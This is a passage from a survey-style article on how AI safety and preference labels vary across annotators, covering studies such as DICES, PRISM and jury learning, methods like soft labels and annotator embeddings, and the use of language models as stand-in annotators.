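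Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A single "yes" to any of the 16 questions made a rating "unsafe", so a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, would rate 28% of harmless conversations "unsafe".

Even so, the raters were more lenient than the in-house safety experts. The majority verdict differed from the expert label for 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts write the rating guidelines, so their labels are probably the better measure of whether a conversation breaks the company's rules. To learn what users would consider unsafe, the raters' labels are better evidence.

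*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the disagreement in DICES-350 follows demographic lines. It divided agreement within a group, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, by agreement between the group's members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To see how easily chance could produce a given ratio, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and recalculated it.

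| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender alone made no significant difference. Of the ratios in the table, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and there were just nine White men. They chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". The nine Asian women agreed less with each other than with the other raters, so one of them would not represent the group well. Agreement was low in every group, so a rater's race and gender are weak predictors of how that person will label a conversation. The same method found more significant group differences in the 21-country ratings of offensive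 comments, which came from over 4,000 people.

Culture has a similarly modest effect. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their countries. They grouped countries using a map based on the World Values Survey. Its axes run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone improved predictions of the ratings after allowing for demographics. On average, cultural zone explained about 5% of the differences between raters.

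A small average effect can still change many labels. Raters in India and the United States labelled the 990 conversations in the larger DICES collection. For 130 conversations, the majority in only one country judged the conversation unsafe, and in 107 of these cases that country was India. A company that recruited only American raters would label those 107 safe. Some of the 130 differences are narrow, however. With 26 raters in each country, a conversation would be counted if 15 raters in one country and 11 in the other judged it unsafe. Across most of the datasets, about 10% of items were judged unsafe by only one cultural group, and a stricter threshold reduced this to about 3%.

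Harm ratings seem to depend more on the request than on the rater. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests, most of them chosen to be borderline. Features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographics, values and other traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm, where developers most need labels.

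### Preferences across groups and countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening message, each from a different model. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, so PRISM has more divisive material than ordinary use would produce.

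Participants agreed about some of what they wanted. They rated beforehand how important it was that a chatbot be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average scores were 86 to 89 out of 100. The average score for reflecting their values was 54, and the answers varied widely.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because the ranking also changed a lot between random samples of 100 people. In a later study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

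Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small panels choose one model for everybody. Panels drawn from a single group, such as men, tended to choose models that other people liked less. No model pleased a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time against three others, compared with the 25% expected if all four had been equally good, so people's preferences overlapped considerably.

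### How much everyday requests divide people

Most people use chatbots mainly for things like recipes, summaries and working code, not to argue about abortion. A defender of reward models can reasonably say that people largely agree on what makes a good response to such requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had compared answers to mostly real requests. Excluding pairs where all annotators were nearly indifferent, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in small samples of these pairs.

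| Cause (a pair can have several) | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |
| Different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16 | 0 |

Most of these disagreements were about style or an unclear request. They matter less than a dispute about what is harmful, but reward models handle them badly. One model learned to predict helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model scored it 1.57 points higher on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. A chatbot trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for an answer that divides people as for one that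 everyone prefers. Keeping the individual ratings may help. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which this reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

Annotators may also seem to agree because the answers they see are so alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had written or edited some of the answers to express opposing values. People in every country were divided over them, although the average preference was close to the balanced answer. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards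 secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

Someone who wants a religious answer cannot choose one if all the answers on offer are secular. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking the model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Community Alignment, a dataset collected with this method, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Anthropic's older dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people.

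*PLURAL* (2026) covers more countries without asking anyone to compare answers. It turns responses to an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on this data represented their national values better. The labels still depend on a program's prediction of which answer a person with certain survey responses would choose. A chatbot that reflects a country's average values could also serve that country's minorities worse.

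The defence therefore holds for a large share of ordinary requests, especially those with a correct answer. It is weaker where annotators have never seen a real alternative. The frequency of disagreement also does not show how important the disagreements are. For example, questions about Pell Grants might be rare in the college chatbot's data but still matter greatly to the students who ask them.

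### Written principles, public input and adjustable behaviour

Large developers no longer rely on annotators' preferences alone. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a detailed description of the values and behaviour it intends for its chatbot, Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to create artificial examples and to rank answers. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that guides both training and evaluation.

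Written principles can settle which criterion applies, for instance by putting safety before helpfulness when a request is dangerous. Anthropic's mixed labels left this open. People can still disagree about what the principles should be and how to apply them. Those who agree that a chatbot should avoid harm, for example, may disagree about how that applies to the question on disciplining a pet.

Language models increasingly judge which answer better fits the principles. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this moves important decisions from the people who supply the data to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. The model may not accurately predict how different groups would decide. Saakyan and colleagues had four language models predict the safety verdicts of raters from four cultural groups. On the only dataset that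 covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe".

Some developers ask the public about the principles their chatbots should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how a team that included Anthropic researchers collected principles from members of the public and trained a model on them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported that respondents largely agreed with the document and that it had made changes where they did not.

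A survey like this can show that a rule is unpopular, and broad agreement with a rule gives a company some grounds for keeping it. But someone must still decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, so the problem of aggregation applies to rules too. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten people in a representative sample of 1,000. The company also decides which objections to act on.

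A chatbot whose behaviour users can adjust does not need a single answer for everyone. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the Model Spec aims to give users, and developers who build on OpenAI's models, substantial control within fixed limits. This control suits disagreements about length, format and tone, which were common in both datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. A grieving user who wants religious comfort can ask for it, even if another answer has a higher average score.

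Many users will presumably never change the settings, so the default still matters. The fixed limits also require one decision for everyone about what is harmful. Individual settings cannot replace that decision when an answer affects someone other than the user, such as the target of an insulting message the user requested.

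## Training models that keep annotators' disagreement

Majority voting reduces annotators' conflicting labels to a single label before training. Perspectivism is the proposal to train on the individual labels instead. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on the subject and describes a shift away from early methods, which treated disagreement as noise around one true label. A method from 1979, for example, estimated each annotator's error rates to infer the most probable correct answer. Perspectivists treat at least some of the disagreement as information about how people interpret a text, and they build models that predict the disagreement.

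### Soft labels

If two of five annotators call a comment offensive, its soft label is 0.4 for "offensive" and 0.6 for "not offensive". The model trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, with these shares in place of a single answer:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ,

where qₖ is the share of annotators who chose category k and pₖ is the model's probability for it. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which has the same minimum.

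If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and the target is 0.4, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for "offensive" is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Training therefore lowers the score until the probability reaches 0.4. With the majority label, "not offensive", the slope would be 0.7, and training would keep pushing the probability towards zero.

The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses for the five individual labels, so using it is equivalent to training on every label without recording which annotator gave it. The method cannot distinguish a comment that offends two-fifths of every group from one that offends everyone in a group that makes up two-fifths of the annotators, and nobody else.

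### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of who gave each label by giving each annotator a separate output. A shared language model, BERT, turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator converts this list into a predicted label. If only annotators 3 and 11 labelled a post, the program adds up the losses for their two outputs and ignores the others. The shared model is trained on all the labels, and each small layer only on one person's. For a new post, every output gives a prediction, and the developer can count these as votes.

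They tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. They compared it with BERT trained on majority labels, and scored both against the majority label using F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags).

| Trained on | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
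|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| One output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the new model missed more hateful posts than the older one. Everyone who annotated the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labeled it hateful, but only 44% of the model's outputs for it were "hateful". A platform that worries most about missed hate speech might prefer the older model.

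Results on six emotion labels were mixed. The new design did better on two emotions, or on four after the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, but most differences were within the variation between runs. The clearer benefit is a measure of uncertainty. Davani and colleagues multiplied the share of outputs that predicted "hateful" by the share that did not, which gives a score of at most 0.25. This product averaged 0.17 for posts where the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 where it got it right. A platform could therefore send the posts with the highest scores to a human moderator.

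### Annotator embeddings

Separate outputs work less well with thousands of annotators who each label a few texts. An annotator embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns for each person. The model feeds it, together with the list for the text, into one shared network φ:

p(y | text i, annotator j) = softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ)),

where hᵢ describes the text and eⱼ the annotator. People who label alike can end up with similar lists, so the model can use one person's labels to improve its predictions for another.

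Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) compared the designs directly in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*. Crowdworkers had judged how two sentences were connected, for instance by cause or contrast, and each item had ten labels. The researchers ran the experiment with 5 broad categories and with 17 narrower ones.

| Accuracy (%) of a model trained on | Majority label, 5 categories | Majority label, 17 categories | Individual labels, 5 categories | Individual labels, 17 categories |
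|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 58 | 44 | 44 | 28 |
| Soft labels | 60 | 47 | 46 | 29 |
| One output per annotator | 39 | 3 | 34 | 10 |
| Annotator embeddings | 70 | 40 | 84 | 44 |

Embeddings best predicted individual annotators' labels, but with 17 categories they were worse than soft labels at predicting the majority label. Soft labels also most closely matched the full distribution of votes over those categories. They never beat majority-vote training by more than three points of accuracy here, so their main advantage is better probabilities. Separate outputs had worked for a yes-or-no question about hate speech but failed with many categories.

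*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a compromise that groups annotators by how much they agree and models each group instead of each person. On several datasets, this did better than both training on majority votes and modeling each annotator, and it took less compute to train than the latter.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a developer usually needs to know who disagrees as well as how many. Their system learns embeddings for the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. It combines them in a network similar to those that recommend films, and predicts the toxicity score each annotator would give. The user then fills the twelve seats of a jury by naming people or by choosing characteristics such as "woman" or "conservative". The system draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit, averages the predicted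 scores within each jury, and returns the median jury's verdict.

A jury system can give a different result from a soft-label model. For the earlier post, which 30% of group A and 80% of the smaller group B would call offensive, a well-trained soft-label model outputs 0.40, which a cut-off of 0.5 turns into "not offensive". A jury system that predicts the same individual votes gives an answer that depends on how many seats each group gets.

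| Jury | Average votes for "offensive" | Juries with at least seven such votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from A, 2 from B | 4.6 | 11 |
| 6 from A, 6 from B | 6.6 | 53 |
| 3 from A, 9 from B | 8.1 | 87 |

The evenly divided jury finds the post offensive, but 47% of juries with the same composition would not. The interface displays this percentage and searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Users can also vary the jury's composition by subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about harassment of women.

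Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments that 17,280 Americans had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every annotator. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. On comments with ten raters, the system's error in predicting the average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

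The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. Compared with the annotator pool, these juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members. Using them changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments the annotators had disagreed about. Whether the new decisions were better depends on whose views should have counted.

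### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements competition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The four datasets covered irony in nine languages, sarcasm rated on a six-point scale, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another.

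| Dataset | Number of annotators | Distribution error, best team | Distribution error, baseline | Individual error, best team | Individual error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Same question | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Sentence follows | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Lower scores are better, and the baseline always gives the most frequent answer. The scores are not comparable between rows. For irony, the distribution error is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of the two labels, so 0.42 means that the best team misjudged the share of "ironic" labels by about 21 percentage points on average. The two datasets with rating scales use a distance that also counts how many points on the scale a prediction is off. The competition had no baseline model trained on majority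 votes, so it ranks the methods against each other but does not measure what they gain over ordinary training.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, is a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets in which annotators disagreed and then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it receives as many of that person's earlier labels as fit in the prompt. Removing these examples made its predictions much worse, while removing demographic details had little effect. The three best teams all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then calculated the distribution from those predictions.

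The large gains on the two small datasets may not carry over to new comments on a website. Annotators of those datasets had written a reason for every label, and the best systems used these reasons, which can reveal the label. New comments come without them. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the methods work for new annotators.

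### The dispute over demographic data

Choosing jurors by gender or race helps to represent a group's views only if they differ from other groups' views. Some studies of offensive language have found such differences, but these may not help to predict a particular person's labels.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether annotators' demographic groups help a model predict their labels, using part of the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. Their model had a separate output for each of 5,002 annotators, and they added a layer shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexuality. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. Real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with random groups or with the model without the added layer. For labels given by women, F1 was 62.23 without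 groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average. A real difference between groups may not help predict what individuals will do. For example, if 35% of one group and 45% of another call a comment offensive, the best guess for any member of either group is still "not offensive".

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion, partly using the same toxicity dataset. They gave the model an annotator's whole profile at once, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. An additional loss makes the model's representations of two annotators more similar when they agree about a text and less similar when they disagree.

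| F1 on individual labels | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| One output per annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and whole profile | 0.681 | 0.634 |
| Text and whole profile, with the additional loss | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin think the 2023 experiment found nothing because most annotators had contributed only about 20 labels, too few to train an output for each annotator. They also argue that single attributes are too coarse, a possibility Orlikowski and colleagues had raised themselves.

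A full demographic profile can identify an individual annotator. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 labels from five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Adding the annotator's age, gender, race and education to the text improved its predictions a little. Adding an arbitrary annotator ID number improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. The demographic details helped mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model was using the combination as an ID. For annotators it had not seen in training, the details did not improve predictions over the text alone.

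Zhang and Çöltekin split their data into training and test sets by text, not by annotator. Their counts imply that all but one of the 2,263 people in the hate speech test set had also labelled training data, as had about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test set. Their main comparison also includes no model given annotator IDs as embeddings. The higher scores may therefore come partly from recognising individual annotators. Testing on new annotators would show whether people with similar profiles label alike.

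For now, annotators' earlier labels predict their new labels better than their demographics do. In jury learning, a version given only the annotators' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full system and 0.90 for the standard model. However, one team in the 2025 competition found that nationality and ethnicity improved its model. Demographic records can also show who is missing from the annotator pool, whether or not they improve prediction.

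### Separating mistakes from real differences

Training a model on every annotator's labels also means training it on their mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the question has two possible answers and slips are random, that rate implies that about 15% of answers depart from the annotator's usual view in ways no model could predict.

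Asking annotators for their reasons can help to identify mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) count a label as an error if the annotator had no valid reason for it, and differing labels with valid reasons as genuine variation. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels and then reviewed them all, producing the data that Chew and colleagues later reanalysed. If two conflicting labels both pass this review, the disagreement is probably genuine, but if annotators reject their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but people did better.

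Reviewing annotators' reasons works best when reviewers agree on what counts as a valid reason. They may agree when judging whether one sentence follows from another. But when judging whether a joke is racist, a mostly white panel might reject a Black annotator's reason as invalid, and the review would then remove the disagreement it was meant to protect.

Annotators' confidence can also help distinguish real disagreement from guessing. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether a statement followed from a caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph that the caption described. When the five split three to two over a caption, their average confidence was still 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous, so most of them were apparently not just guessing. The researchers also compared 850 pairs of explanations.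 In 157 of them, the annotator had kept the same label for a different reason, which the labels alone would not show.

An annotator's consistency over many items is better evidence of real disagreement than any single answer. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a program identify which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% of the time from the average of fifty, where chance would be 25%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such stable habits, but part of the pattern is writing style, and someone who misunderstands the instructions can also be consistent.

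### Language models as stand-in annotators

Instead of recruiting a varied group of annotators, some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of each group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. The models answered as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of actual members and, to detect misportrayal, with those of outsiders imitating the group.

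On questions about life in America, the models' answers for White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision were mostly closer to outsiders' imitations of these groups than to members' own answers. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it referred to being unable to see crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text, which often mentions a group but seldom identifies the author as a member of it.

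On nearly every measure, the models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did, and the two GPT models typically used only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which they say favours likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the full distribution of its training text. Later training on human preferences may have narrowed the GPT models' answers further.

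On annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, the researchers found no misportrayal, partly because changing the identity in the prompt barely changed the answers. They accept that using models to label data may be justified when people would cost too much. But a model whose answers hardly change with the prompted group cannot reproduce that group's disagreement. Prompting with a name typical of Black Americans, instead of the words "Black person", brought answers closer to those of actual members. More random sampling added some variety, but GPT-4's text became nonsense before it was as varied as people's answers. Newer models may do better, although the researchers expect the problems to persist if training methods don't change.

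Social scientists already rely on such labels. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers in eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. The model labelled data in 47 tasks and simulated survey respondents in three. The 27 papers gave no definition of the concept for 29 tasks, and in one case the researchers simply asked the model whether a post was offensive. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, and for most of the rest they gave only one kind of evidence, usually agreement with human labels or with another program's output. In one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

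Agreement with human labels is weak evidence if those labels are poor. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, warn that correlations between models and people can look artificially high when the people are uncertain. They also cite evidence that models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt. Desai and colleagues' advice to collect several kinds of evidence is therefore especially relevant to contested attributes. A researcher could check whether the model's errors differ between groups of annotators, and whether its labels vary as much as the annotators' labels do.

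### Absent people, missing categories and the choice of a jury

A model cannot learn the views of people who never labelled anything. Only 23 of the 5,002 annotators in the 2023 experiment on demographic groups were non-binary, and the accuracy of predictions for them varied widely between runs. Jury learning cannot fill a seat when the data has too few matching annotators, so its developers had to drop about 4% of the seats that moderators requested. Filling those seats would require recruiting more annotators.

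Keeping annotators' disagreement does not add a category to the labelling scheme. If the only labels are "male" and "female", even a jury with many non-binary members has to vote for one or the other.

These methods also can't determine which view should govern an action. A website must either delete a comment or leave it up, even if its model perfectly predicts the views of a 40% minority. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field measure how models perform for different groups without defining what would be fair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company might blame the jury for its own decisions.

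Gordon and colleagues argue that ordinary training also has a jury, though nobody has to defend its composition. In their toxicity data, that jury was 74% White. Jury learning requires somebody to state whose votes count, so people who dislike the choice have something specific to object to. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries and let the public try other compositions.

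This is an advantage over a majority label, whose origins users can seldom discover, but only if the company publishes the jury's makeup. Even then, users learn less from a list of seats than they might expect, because people of the same race and gender often label differently. Users would understand the effect of choosing a different jury much better if they could see the predicted verdicts of several juries on the same comments.
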